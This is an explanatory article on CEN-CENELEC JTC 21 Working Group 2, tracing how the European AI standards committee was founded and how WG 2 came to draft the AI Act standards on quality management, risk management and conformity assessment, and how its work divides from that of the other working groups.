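# CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 2: its founding, its mandate and its place in the committee

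## Why CEN and CENELEC created an AI committee in 2021

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European standards committee for artificial intelligence. Working Group 2 (WG 2), "Operational aspects", is one of its five working groups. It drafts the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment that support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A quality management system is the set of documented policies, procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to keep its products in line with requirements. In its drafts, WG 2 uses "risk management" to mean finding, estimating, controlling and monitoring the risks an AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether specified requirements have been met. WG 2's remit derives from that of JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC announced seven weeks before the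 European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act.

### Standards bodies, committees and working groups

The members of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, are the national standards bodies and committees of 34 countries. Germany's members, for example, are its standards institute, DIN, in CEN and its electrotechnical commission, DKE, in CENELEC. They also represent Germany in the worldwide bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Manufacturers, researchers, public authorities, consumers and other interested parties can help draft a standard, and they agree on its content by consensus, according to DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Standards are generally voluntary unless a contract, law or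 regulation refers to them.

Each technical committee works on one subject. Where a subject concerns both organisations, they can form a joint technical committee (JTC). For example, DKE proposed a joint committee on brain-computer interfaces on 10 November 2025. The proposal went to both organisations' Technical Boards on 3 December in CEN and CENELEC's *New CEN-CLC/JTC on ‘Brain-computer Interfaces’* (2025), with a decision due by 24 February 2026. A committee divides its drafting into work items, each a single approved project, and assigns each item to one working group of experts led by a convenor. The national members comment on the group's drafts in a public Enquiry and then hold a Formal Vote.

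### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Much EU product law follows the New Legislative Framework, in which the legislator writes the goals into law and leaves the technical means of reaching them to standards. In *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, Hilding and Fischer (2024), two consultants at the Danish national standards body, distinguish between the mandatory law on AI, whose goals are a political decision, and the technical standards that JTC 21 develops.

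The Commission issues a standardisation request, a decision asking the European standards bodies to write standards that support a law. A standard they write in response is a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, following it brings a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and only those. Under the AI Act, this presumption matters most to the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

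Two speakers at a Danish Standards webinar on 7 June 2021 showed why such detail was needed. In the slides, Dansk Standard's *Webinar om kommende retningslinjer for kunstig intelligens* (2021), Rasmus Hauch of the company 2021.AI quoted the draft law's requirement that high-risk AI systems reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and put a question mark next to it. (High-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, fall into the categories subject to the AI Act's main product requirements.) Anders Kofod-Petersen of the Alexandra Institute, who chaired the Danish national committee on AI, asked what developers mean when they call an algorithm precise, and listed several competing measures: accuracy, precision and recall, the F-score, and the ROC curve. The maker of a recruitment tool could not tell from the law alone which of these to report.

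### From a temporary group to a permanent committee

The Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018, and CEN and CENELEC held a stakeholder workshop in Belgium that September. In their notice on CORDIS (2018), the EU's research portal, the organisers argued that AI needed European standards to prevent fragmentation of the digital single market and to keep the approach centred on people.

The next step was the CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on AI, a temporary body formed to draw up a road map for European AI standards. Sources give different starting dates for the group. The European Commission gives December 2018 in its rolling plan for ICT standardisation, while DIN and DKE, a CEN and CENELEC workshop programme, and the group's co-chair, Patrick Bezombes, all give 2019. 2019 is the better date for the start of the work because it comes from the people who ran the group. CEN and CENELEC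 may well have decided to form it in December 2018, which would explain the earlier date, but this is a guess.

The Focus Group produced two documents. One was a response to the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, which had sketched several models of regulation. The other was the road map, completed in September 2020. The group also concluded that CEN and CENELEC should have a dedicated technical committee on AI. A focus group can list the standards that Europe lacks, but writing and maintaining them takes years and requires a permanent committee. In *AI and Cybersecurity*, a conference talk on 8 February 2021, Bezombes (2021) described the group as already in transition to a joint committee on "AI and data". He said one of the field's main difficulties was that AI standards projects were multiplying and overlapping.

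The founders cited a German document as well. DIN and DKE had started their roadmap in October 2019 on behalf of the Federal Ministry of Economic Affairs, and they handed it to the government on 30 November 2020, as recorded in DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*. Some 300 experts identified more than 70 needs for standards and made five central recommendations:

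- data reference models, so that different companies' AI systems can exchange data
- an umbrella standard for the IT security of AI
- a quick initial check of whether a system raises ethical problems at all
- a national programme, "Trusted AI", for testing and certification
- an analysis of use cases to find out where standards are missing

The list does not include a European committee. The roadmap contributed to the founding by providing evidence of demand, above all for conformity assessment. DIN and DKE found that AI systems lacked the reliable quality criteria and test procedures needed to substantiate claims about their trustworthiness. They also urged German organisations to get involved early in European and international work.

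On 3 March 2021 CEN and CENELEC announced that they had established JTC 21 on the basis of the White Paper response and the German roadmap. They did not mention the Focus Group's roadmap. This was probably an oversight, since they cited it in a statement the following month and list it with the other two documents on the committee's current page, *CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 ‘Artificial Intelligence’*. The Focus Group disbanded and passed its documents to the new committee.

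Danish Standards took on the secretariat, which administers the committee's work. JTC 21 held its first meeting on 1 June 2021, with 96 experts from 12 countries and eight people from the Commission. CEN and CENELEC now give that day as the date of establishment, though some accounts count from the announcement three months earlier. The participants adopted the committee's scope and established cooperation with ISO, IEC and ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications. According to Danish Standards, they also set up five working groups. These are very unlikely to have been the present five, because JTC 21 was still planning its "first" working groups in March 2022.

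### What the AI Act proposal changed

Everyone involved in founding JTC 21 had reason to expect a law on AI. Ursula von der Leyen had promised one in July 2019, before she took office as Commission President, and the White Paper had followed. In February 2021 Bezombes said that certification schemes would be at the core of the European legal framework for AI, and that aligning regulation and standards still needed attention. But in March 2021 JTC 21 had no legal text to work from and no deadline.

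The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It had drafted the Act on the pattern of the New Legislative Framework, and therefore relied on harmonised standards for the detailed technical specifications. At a Danish webinar, Andreas Rahlf Hauptmann of the Danish Business Authority explained that the requirements for high-risk systems set goals and left the technical method to standards. On the day of the proposal, in *European Standards support the EU ambitions on Artificial Intelligence*, CEN and CENELEC presented JTC 21 as part of their support for the new regulation. The formal standardisation request came two years later, in May 2023.

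JTC 21 kept its wider purposes, but the AI Act's timetable began to govern its choices. The committee's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) estimated that the Act would require harmonised standards by the end of 2024, and that a European standard usually takes three to five years to develop. The committee expected this constraint to drive its decisions on which standards to adopt from elsewhere and which to develop. Two years later, in its *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, it was still asking how to build solid harmonised standards in two years.

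### The official scope

DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence* gives the committee's full scope in three sentences. Under the first, JTC 21 produces "standardization deliverables" on AI and the related use of data. The term covers technical specifications and technical reports as well as standards, and technical reports only provide information.

The same sentence gives JTC 21 the task of advising other technical committees concerned with AI. Many products that now contain AI have had their own committees for decades. JTC 21 listed about twenty bodies it was supposed to guide, on subjects as varied as medical equipment, railways and cybersecurity. The scope does not let JTC 21 dictate what those committees write.

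Under the second sentence of its scope, JTC 21 "shall also consider" adopting relevant international standards, particularly those from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the international standards committee on AI. The word "consider" leaves JTC 21 free to decline. CEN and CENELEC had been firmer in their March announcement, writing that the committee "will proceed with the identification and adoption" of such standards.

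According to the third sentence of the scope, JTC 21 produces documents that meet European market and societal needs and that "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". The word "primarily" was not in the March announcement. It may reflect the new priority, since the committee adopted its scope in June, after the AI Act proposal. However, a press notice that paraphrases a scope is weak evidence of a change.

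### Adopting international standards or writing European ones

The second and third sentences describe competing approaches. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's documents or draft its own European standards, known as home-grown standards. In February 2021, Bezombes expected adoption to be the norm. He said most SC 42 standards would form the basis of European ones, with separate European initiatives possible on safety, ethics and sovereignty, and perhaps on security.

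Adopting international standards had practical advantages. SC 42 had a head start, with eight published standards and 22 projects in progress by the European Commission's count. Bezombes expected many experts to sit on both committees, and they would lose time redrafting in Europe what they had just agreed internationally. Adoption is also faster, because a finished ISO document can go straight to Enquiry and Formal Vote. Trade is another consideration, since a company that sells inside and outside Europe would rather follow one standard than two. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) credits international standardisation, in its recitals, with helping to consolidate a common vision of trustworthy AI and to remove technical barriers.

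The case for separate European standards is that SC 42 has members from all over the world and was not asked to write standards to fit EU law. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 listed "European specificities" that would call for it to draft its own standards, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, data protection law, the proposed AI Act and the Act's timetable. It added that the EU's ambition to lead in AI might sometimes justify a very proactive agenda.

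The legal part of this argument is hard to rebut, because a provider who follows an international standard that omits risks to fundamental rights would have no presumption of conformity on that point, however good the rest of the standard may be. SC 42 also had less to adopt in 2021 than the size of its programme suggests. Of the ten titles that the Commission listed as published, five dealt with big data, and most of the others were technical reports, which set no requirements for a product to meet.

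JTC 21 at first divided its work sensibly between adopting international standards and writing its own. It chose to adopt ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine-learning systems. It began home-grown work on conformity assessment, natural language processing and AI-enhanced nudging. Europe gives up little by sharing a vocabulary with the rest of the world, but conformity assessment under the AI Act has to fit procedures that exist only in EU law. After the standardisation request, the balance moved further from Bezombes's forecast. The European Files described JTC 21's response as a series of home-grown standards.

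The difficult cases were subjects that SC 42 was already working on and for which the AI Act set its own requirements. When JTC 21 started, SC 42 had two such projects under way, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems. Both overlapped with the subjects assigned to WG 2.

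## How WG 2 came to hold quality management, risk management and conformity assessment

DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2* gives the group's official scope in a single sentence: "This WG deals with operational aspects of AI." The short description in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* adds only that the group addresses "practical implementation issues". Almost anything a company does with an AI system could count as operational, and neither text mentions quality, risk or conformity assessment. The work items that JTC 21 has allocated to WG 2 show what it is responsible for.

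### The documents allocated to WG 2

iTeh Standards' online catalogue page *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2* lists five documents under the group. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* names WG 2 as the body responsible for a sixth. In the document numbers below, EN marks a published European standard, prEN a draft and TR a technical report.

| Document | Subject | Origin | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
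| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Adopted from SC 42 | Published |
| EN ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | Adopted from SC 42 | Published |
| CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024 | Review of conformity assessment methods | Home-grown | Published |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management systems under the AI Act | Home-grown | Published, harmonised standard |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Home-grown | Draft, sent to Enquiry in May 2026 |
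| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | Home-grown | Under development |

CEN and CENELEC describe EN 18286 as the first standard published in support of the AI Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*). EN 18286 has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The risk management draft is at an earlier stage. The German comment period on it, which DIN announced in *AI Risk Management* (2026), closed on 11 November 2026.

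The list may be incomplete. Luxembourg's standards body, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), says JTC 21 is also preparing a checklist for AI risk management and guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure. It does not say which working group is drafting them, but their subject suggests WG 2.

### From the 2022 plan to three home-grown standards

This allocation differs from the committee's first outline of its work. The CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 business plan of March 2022 divided the work into foundational standards, engineering and conformity assessment, with a fourth block on ethical and societal aspects that spanned the other three. Risk management was one of some two dozen topics under "Engineering", along with robustness, bias and explainability. The conformity assessment block covered the operation, maintenance and monitoring of systems in use, as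 well as auditability and traceability. None of the blocks listed quality management systems, although the engineering block included "quality" and "governance".

WG 2 was given both risk management and conformity assessment, although a reader of the plan in 2022 would probably have expected risk management to go to an engineering group and conformity assessment to get its own group. JTC 21 had stated in the plan that the blocks did not fix the titles or scopes of future working groups.

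CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the date on which JTC 21 formed WG 2. The committee probably formed it between March 2022, when it was still planning its first groups, and February 2024, when its slides for an ETSI conference listed WG 2 under its present name.

No public record seems to explain why risk management went to WG 2, either. The work is hard to follow from outside, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, as reported in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

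One plausible reason for grouping risk management with quality management is that risk management under the AI Act is largely an organisational task for the provider. The draft standard has clauses on management duties, staff competence, a written plan and a file of records, which resemble a management system more than an engineering specification. The Act also makes the risk management system part of the quality management system, so separate groups would have had to coordinate constantly. This explanation is inferred from the final allocation of work, and JTC 21 may have had more mundane reasons, such as which experts were available.

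Later events are better documented. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, covers the committee in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. According to a 2024 issue, WG 2 met in Berlin for a full day on 8 April 2024 and was close to agreeing a table of contents for the risk management standard. DIN's *AI Risk Management* gives 9 April as the project's start date. The newsletter's September 2024 issue reports that WG 2 had set up three subgroups on specific points, and its February 2025 issue reports that a task group within WG 2 was in charge of the standard.

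Quality management and conformity assessment reached WG 2 by a different route, because the group itself launched the proposals for both projects in spring 2024. JTC 21 had adopted the proposals by September, and both projects were approved in October. WG 2 therefore helped to define its own mandate, but within limits. According to ETUC, the two projects were meant to answer the Commission's standardisation request.

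### The Commission's two requests

The Commission made its first request, Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. It asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. WG 2 now has three of them: risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 decided which working group would draft each standard, as the request did not mention any.

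In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of significant delays. The Act had entered into force the month before, and its final text differed from the proposal. The Commission first planned to amend the request, and in January 2025 it circulated the *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) for comment. In June it chose to replace the request instead, "in the interest of clarity". The new decision, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), is numbered C(2025)3871 and also has the reference number M/613. It kept the same ten subjects, but the Commission now asked for harmonised standards that follow the adopted Act article by article.

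For WG 2's subjects, the Commission asked for the following:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The specifications must cover every element of the article. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, and managing it is a continuous process over the whole life of the system.
- **Quality management (Article 17).** The specifications must again cover every element of the article, including the monitoring of systems after they go on the market.
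- **Conformity assessment (Article 43).** The documents must set out procedures for assessing both high-risk systems and providers' quality management systems. They must deal with assessment by the provider itself and with assessment by an outside body.

For nine subjects on the list, including risk and quality management, the Commission asked for harmonised standards "and if necessary" other documents, but for conformity assessment it asked for harmonised standards *or* other documents. CEN and CENELEC could therefore meet that part of the request with, for example, a technical specification, which would carry no presumption of conformity.

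The request also gave WG 2 work on technical documentation, which its titles do not mention. Article 11 of the Act requires providers to draw up this documentation for each high-risk system. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 11 in the other standards, "particularly on the quality management system", rather than in a separate standard. It also singled out quality management and conformity assessment as areas where the drafters should consider the costs to small companies.

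The deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. WG 2 missed it on all three subjects. EN 18286, the furthest advanced, went out for Enquiry on 30 October 2025.

### What each subject examines

Quality management, risk management and conformity assessment are easy to confuse because a provider, such as a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, will deal with all three for the same product.

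Quality management concerns the company, including whether it has assigned someone to decide if a software update needs a new assessment, and whether it has procedures for handling training data and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. In the draft of EN 18286 that went to Enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), quality means compliance with all the AI Act's requirements on providers. A company whose ranking tool satisfies its customers could therefore still have a deficient quality management system. A company that already runs such a system under other legislation, as makers of medical devices do, can add the new requirements to it instead of building a second one.

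Risk management concerns the tool and the people it affects. The company has to work out how the tool might cause harm, for example by ranking older applicants lower, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. It then reduces the risk and checks that its measures keep working. The current draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires the provider to set objective criteria for the risks it will accept, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". WG 2 is thus writing a method for making these decisions while leaving the provider to decide how much risk to accept. Other product standards take this approach to physical injury, but it is more contentious for discrimination. The draft has a separate annex on setting such criteria for fundamental rights.

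Conformity assessment is the check that the tool and the company's quality management system meet the requirements. For most high-risk systems, the provider can do this itself through the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. The procedure in Annex VII involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. In both cases the assessor examines the quality management system, which includes the risk management system. A weakness in the company's risk management would therefore also be a weakness in its quality management, and would show up in the conformity assessment.

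WG 2's conformity assessment work has changed direction since it began. The group's technical report, TR 17894, reviews existing methods and looks for gaps. It came out in December 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The framework standard, prEN 18285, was to go further. When the project was approved in October 2024, the standard was mainly for developers, owners and operators of certification schemes, as the earlier scope in Genorma's *AI Conformity assessment framework* shows. The current scope, which DIN publishes, is for providers of high-risk systems who are preparing or carrying out an assessment, and it now cites Article 43 and Annexes VI and VII. This fits the Act much better, since providers will carry out most of the assessments it requires.

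### The committee for assessment bodies

The change also moved WG 2 further away from another committee with a similar subject, CEN-CENELEC JTC 1, "Criteria for conformity assessment bodies". This JTC 1 is unrelated to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent of SC 42. It writes standards for the organisations that test, inspect, certify and accredit, whatever the product. Its standards support more than 40 sector-specific EU laws, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Conformity Assessment*.

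When a notified body examines a biometric identification system, JTC 1's standards cover the body's general competence to carry out inspections, and WG 2's cover the steps that an assessment of an AI system should include. The boundary is less clear for certification schemes, because JTC 1 also works on general guidance for designing them. The first version of prEN 18285, which was written for scheme developers, came close to overlapping with that work.

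On 11 October 2024, five days before prEN 18285 was approved, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to develop international guidance on AI conformity assessment schemes jointly with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The work went to a shared group and is now ISO/IEC 42007. This project may have made a European document for scheme developers less necessary, but JTC 21 has not publicly given this as its reason for changing the scope.

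### Whether the international standards could have sufficed

WG 2 already had two international standards that dealt, at least by title, with quality and risk management. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, more than two years before EN 18286, and many companies would have preferred to use it for the AI Act as well. Why did WG 2 need to write anything new?

The usual answer is that the two international standards centre on the organisation, while the Act protects people. Their scopes support this well. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation develop, provide or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on how organisations can manage their AI-related risk and make this part of their activities. For the company with the ranking tool, a lawsuit or a loss of reputation would be such a risk, and unfair rejections would matter partly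 because they might lead to one. WG 2 explicitly departed from this approach, writing that its own risk management draft "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

A company using ISO/IEC 42001 may well decide that avoiding harm to applicants is one of its objectives, and the standard's scope includes meeting "applicable requirements", which would include those of the AI Act. But this general reference does not show a provider how to comply, and the Commission asked for standards with enough technical detail to ensure compliance.

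The practical objections to the international standards seem stronger. ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance that organisations may adapt as they like, so a provider cannot fail to meet it. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but it lets organisations select from a list of controls. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider. Otherwise a company could drop a control that the Act makes compulsory and still conform to the standard.

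ISO/IEC 42001 also has gaps. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared it with six things that a provider's system needs under Article 17 and found nothing in it on three of them: a strategy for regulatory compliance, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities and notified bodies. It found partial matches for the other three (design and testing, data management, and monitoring after sale). BSI sells both standards and so benefits if companies need both, but the omissions it lists concern duties specific to EU law, which a worldwide standard is unlikely to cover.

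The Commission had reached a similar view by May 2024, when, according to Leon Smith, its AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act. In its January 2025 draft, the Commission named compatibility with the Act as one of the conditions for basing a harmonised standard on ISO or IEC work. By June it had hardened this position and decided that harmonised standards should not build on such work unless the drafters could ensure compatibility.

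Adopting international standards generally saves time and eases trade, and those advantages applied here too. Writing a new standard took so long that WG 2 missed the Commission's deadline, and companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 face extra work even where the two standards have much the same requirements. The Act also directs CEN and CENELEC to help strengthen global cooperation on standards and to take account of international standards that are consistent with EU values. These are real drawbacks to writing a new standard, but they do not show that ISO/IEC 42001 could have met the requirements of Article 17. JTC 21 could have adopted it with a European supplement, but the supplement would have had to fill the gaps and make the optional controls compulsory. That might not have been quicker to write or easier to use.

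Alignment with international standards had a better chance in risk management, where JTC 21 could have developed a new standard jointly with ISO and IEC, aimed from the start at harm to people. According to ETUC, JTC 21 had declined to do so by September 2024, citing the "specificities of the European context". The decision is understandable given SC 42's worldwide membership, but it gives providers outside the EU less reason to use the resulting standard.

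WG 2 still draws on international standards. The risk management draft takes its definition of a risk management file from EN ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, and adapts its definition of risk management from a related ISO/IEC guide. Both documents also deal with harm from a product. The draft has an annex on ISO 31000, the general standard on organisational risk, and the Enquiry draft of EN 18286 has annexes that map its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. In *BS EN 18286:2026*, BSI tells companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 that they can work from this mapping. They can keep much of what they have built but will need to add procedures for matters such as reporting serious incidents.

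## Where WG 2's work ends and that of WG 3, WG 4 and WG 5 begins

JTC 21's other working groups have official scopes as short as WG 2's, and the scopes alone don't show which group does which work. A provider's duty to prevent discrimination, for example, could be an "operational" aspect of AI (WG 2), an "engineering" aspect (WG 3) or a "societal" one (WG 4). The boundaries are set in the individual projects. CEN's rules require a technical committee to specify exactly what each piece of work covers and leaves out, and require a convenor who is in doubt to ask the committee. JTC 21 keeps its drafting projects confidential, so outsiders have to infer the boundaries from the work items and from the drafts that reach public comment.

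### The other working groups

The convenors in this table come from the slides of Hilding and Fischer, dated 2 May 2024.

| Group | Title | Convenors, May 2024 | Main work items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Strategic Advisory Group | Patrick Bezombes, Francisco Medeiros | Overview of the standards' architecture |
| WG 2 | Operational aspects | Emilia Tantar, Ansgar Koene | Quality management, risk management, conformity assessment |
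| WG 3 | Engineering aspects | James Davenport, Anders Kofod-Petersen | Datasets, bias, methods for testing accuracy and robustness, international logging standard |
| WG 4 | Foundational and societal aspects | Laurence Devillers | Terminology, trustworthiness framework, transparency taxonomy, ethics, environmental impact |
| WG 5 | Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems | None listed | Cybersecurity specifications |

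Some of these names are probably out of date. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an undated page from a project that funds experts' work on standards, lists Bezombes, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug and Enrico Panai as convenors but does not give their groups. Panai was editing a WG 4 standard in 2024 and may have taken over that group since. Seyerlein-Klug may lead WG 5, but this is even more of a guess.

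WG 1 advises the committee and coordinates the other groups. ETUC reported in early 2024 that WG 1's work included how standards for all sectors should fit with those for a single sector, such as health or transport.

WG 3 deals with "technical aspects of engineering for AI", according to DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 3*. CEN-CENELEC assigns it the bias standard, prEN 18283. JTC 21's internal dashboard of 31 August 2024, which the committee published in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), also lists the dataset standard, prEN 18284, under WG 3. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), both projects were still under WG 3 in December 2025, and the dataset project was short of contributions.

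DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 4* gives WG 4's scope as "foundational and societal aspects of AI". The foundational part includes the two international standards on terminology and machine learning that JTC 21 adopted early on, and the transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792. iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 4* describes the taxonomy as a classification of the information that different people may need about an AI system.

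The group's largest project is the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229. JTC 21's dashboard marked it as relevant to seven headings of the Commission's request, more than any other work item. It began in March 2024 as a single document of concepts and "high-level horizontal requirements", according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. WG 4 had split it into two parts by late 2025 and has since split it further, with separate parts for logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

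Two groups therefore deal with accuracy. WG 3 works on ways of measuring it, with one standard for language systems and another for computer vision. In 2024 WG 4 decided to cover accuracy thresholds in the trustworthiness framework. By then Kofod-Petersen, who had asked in 2021 what developers mean when they call an algorithm precise, was leading one of the two groups.

### WG 5 and its unnamed partner

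JTC 21 probably formed WG 5 in 2023 or January 2024. A 2023 data sheet from Portail Qualité shows only four working groups, while the committee's slides of 5 February 2024 show five. Hilding and Fischer still marked WG 5 as new in May 2024.

CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have stated publicly with whom WG 5 is "joint". The most likely partner is CEN-CENELEC JTC 13, the committee for cybersecurity and data protection. JTC 21's February 2024 slides describe a plan to bring in experts from other committees and give JTC 13 as an example. This plan also suggests that WG 5 exists because JTC 21 needed people who already wrote cybersecurity standards to help produce the one the Commission had asked for.

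WG 5's remit is more tentative than those of the other groups. According to DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 5*, it "will explore ways and means" of meeting the specific security needs of AI systems. By September 2024 JTC 21 had approved a concrete project, now prEN 18282, and had concluded that privacy needed no harmonised standard under the AI Act because EU data protection law already covers it. WG 5 kept one related problem, which is how attackers extract data from AI systems.

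### A rule of division, and where it fails

These allocations suggest that WG 2 defines the process a provider must run, while WG 3 supplies the technical measures that process needs, WG 4 the concepts and WG 5 the security controls. JTC 21 has not published this division as a rule. It is an inference from the work items, some of which do not fit it.

In August 2024, for instance, WG 2 was considering whether to adopt an international document on testing AI systems, which sounds like engineering. It also planned to start a catalogue in 2026 of risks for providers to look for. It had set earlier contributions aside to speed up work on the risk management standard, which covers how to look for risks. The guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure seems from its title to belong to WG 2, but ETUC lists it under WG 4.

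Logging is harder to assign to one group because WG 2, WG 3 and WG 4 all have a share in it. WG 3 follows ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information recorded. WG 4 drafts the European requirements. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in its May 2026 draft, requires that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. To decide which events to log, the provider must look at the hazardous situations it has found through WG 2's risk management process. If the harm from such a situation would be irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Other logged events are used to monitor products after sale, which falls under WG 2's quality management standard.

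The rule is right about the direction of this dependence, since WG 2's process produces the list of hazards and WG 4's standard uses it. But it is wrong to describe WG 4 as a supplier of concepts, because the logging draft contains binding requirements, including a process requirement to keep reassessing which events to log.

Human oversight is a similar case. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) confirms that it belongs to WG 4 and gives the draft's table of contents. The public could comment on the draft in Germany until 7 October 2026. Its section on "risk-management integration" covers identifying risk scenarios and how quickly a person must be able to react. Later sections cover technical functions, such as the ability to override an output or put the system into a safe state. WG 4 is therefore writing process steps and technical measures in the same document.

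A better version of the rule would be that WG 2 writes the general process for the provider, while WG 4 and WG 5 write requirements for particular properties the Act demands of the system. WG 3 provides methods for measuring and correcting the system and its data. This version is less tidy, but it fits logging and human oversight.

A document's subject is a poor guide to which group will write the requirements on it. Fundamental rights, for example, would ordinarily count as a "societal" subject, and WG 4 is preparing a document on assessing a system's impact on them. In 2024 the committee had not decided whether this would be a standard or a technical report. It now plans a technical report, so the binding text comes from WG 2, whose risk management standard counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, the Greek standards body's copy of WG 2's draft quality management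 standard, refers readers to an annex of the risk management draft for more on these rights.

Data poisoning, or tampering with training data, involves WG 2, WG 3 and WG 5 at once. Suppose someone alters the training data for a recruitment tool so that the tool marks down older applicants. The dataset is now incorrect, which concerns WG 3, and the tampering is an attack, which concerns WG 5. The tampering may also be a hazard for WG 2's purposes. According to a note reproduced with WG 2's definition of the term in the logging draft, threats to an AI system are hazards "only if they are themselves a source of harm".

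This filter seems sensible. Poisoning that only makes the tool less useful to employers would probably stay with the security specialists, and poisoning that leads to discrimination would enter the risk management process. But the wording would let a provider argue that the source of harm is the biased scoring and not the tampering. That reading would be perverse, because the provider would then manage the effect and ignore its cause. WG 2 could easily rule it out with a clearer note.

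In August 2024 JTC 21 listed an item for both WG 2 and WG 5 on how an assessor should check a system's defences against attacks specific to AI, but it had no approved project. The committee wanted the Commission to say whether the method should go into the security standard or a separate document. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of the committee's major projects shows no separate document, so the groups may have chosen to put the method in the security standard or dropped the item.

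### One finding, followed through the groups

Suppose a provider finds, some months after launching a recruitment tool, that it scores applicants over 50 lower than younger applicants with similar experience. Nobody has complained, because rejected applicants do not see their scores.

The provider starts with WG 2's risk management standard. The lack of complaints does not rule out harm, because WG 2's definition of harm includes economic interference with fundamental rights "irrespective of the rightsholder's awareness". The provider judges the risk by its own criteria and concludes that it has to act.

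To find the cause, the provider turns to WG 3's standards. The dataset standard is to define metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness, and these might show that the training data came mostly from companies with young staff. The bias standard covers both the data and bias that results from design choices. For instance, the developers may have given weight to how recently a person graduated, which would put older applicants at a disadvantage even with perfect data. The provider corrects the fault, retrains the tool and measures the gap between age groups again.

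Some difference between age groups will probably remain, and under WG 2's standard the provider has to decide whether it is small enough. If WG 3's bias standard also sets no limit, no harmonised standard will set one, and an applicant would have reason to object. But a single limit for every kind of AI system would be hard to defend, and experts from 34 countries might never agree on one.

WG 4's documents cover transparency, human oversight and logging. Under the transparency part of the trustworthiness framework, the provider decides what to tell employers who use the tool about the remaining gap. Under the human oversight part, it checks that recruiters can disregard or override a score, and tests whether they trust the scores too readily. The logging part determines whether records exist of the months before anyone noticed the problem. Losing a job that has since gone to someone else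 is arguably irreversible harm, so the provider may have to keep those records for a long time.

The provider should also rule out tampering, for which it would use WG 5's cybersecurity specifications. It should do this before retraining, because an attacker who altered the data once could do it again.

The quality management standard, also from WG 2, covers the decisions needed to coordinate this work. Someone with the authority has to approve the retrained tool, update its technical documentation and decide whether the authorities need to be told. The company must also determine whether retraining was a substantial modification, which is a change that it had not planned for at the first conformity assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or intended purpose. If it was, the company assesses the tool again, using WG 2's conformity assessment framework.

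A small company could easily find this exhausting. It has one problem, and it needs documents from four working groups to deal with it.

### How the documents refer to one another

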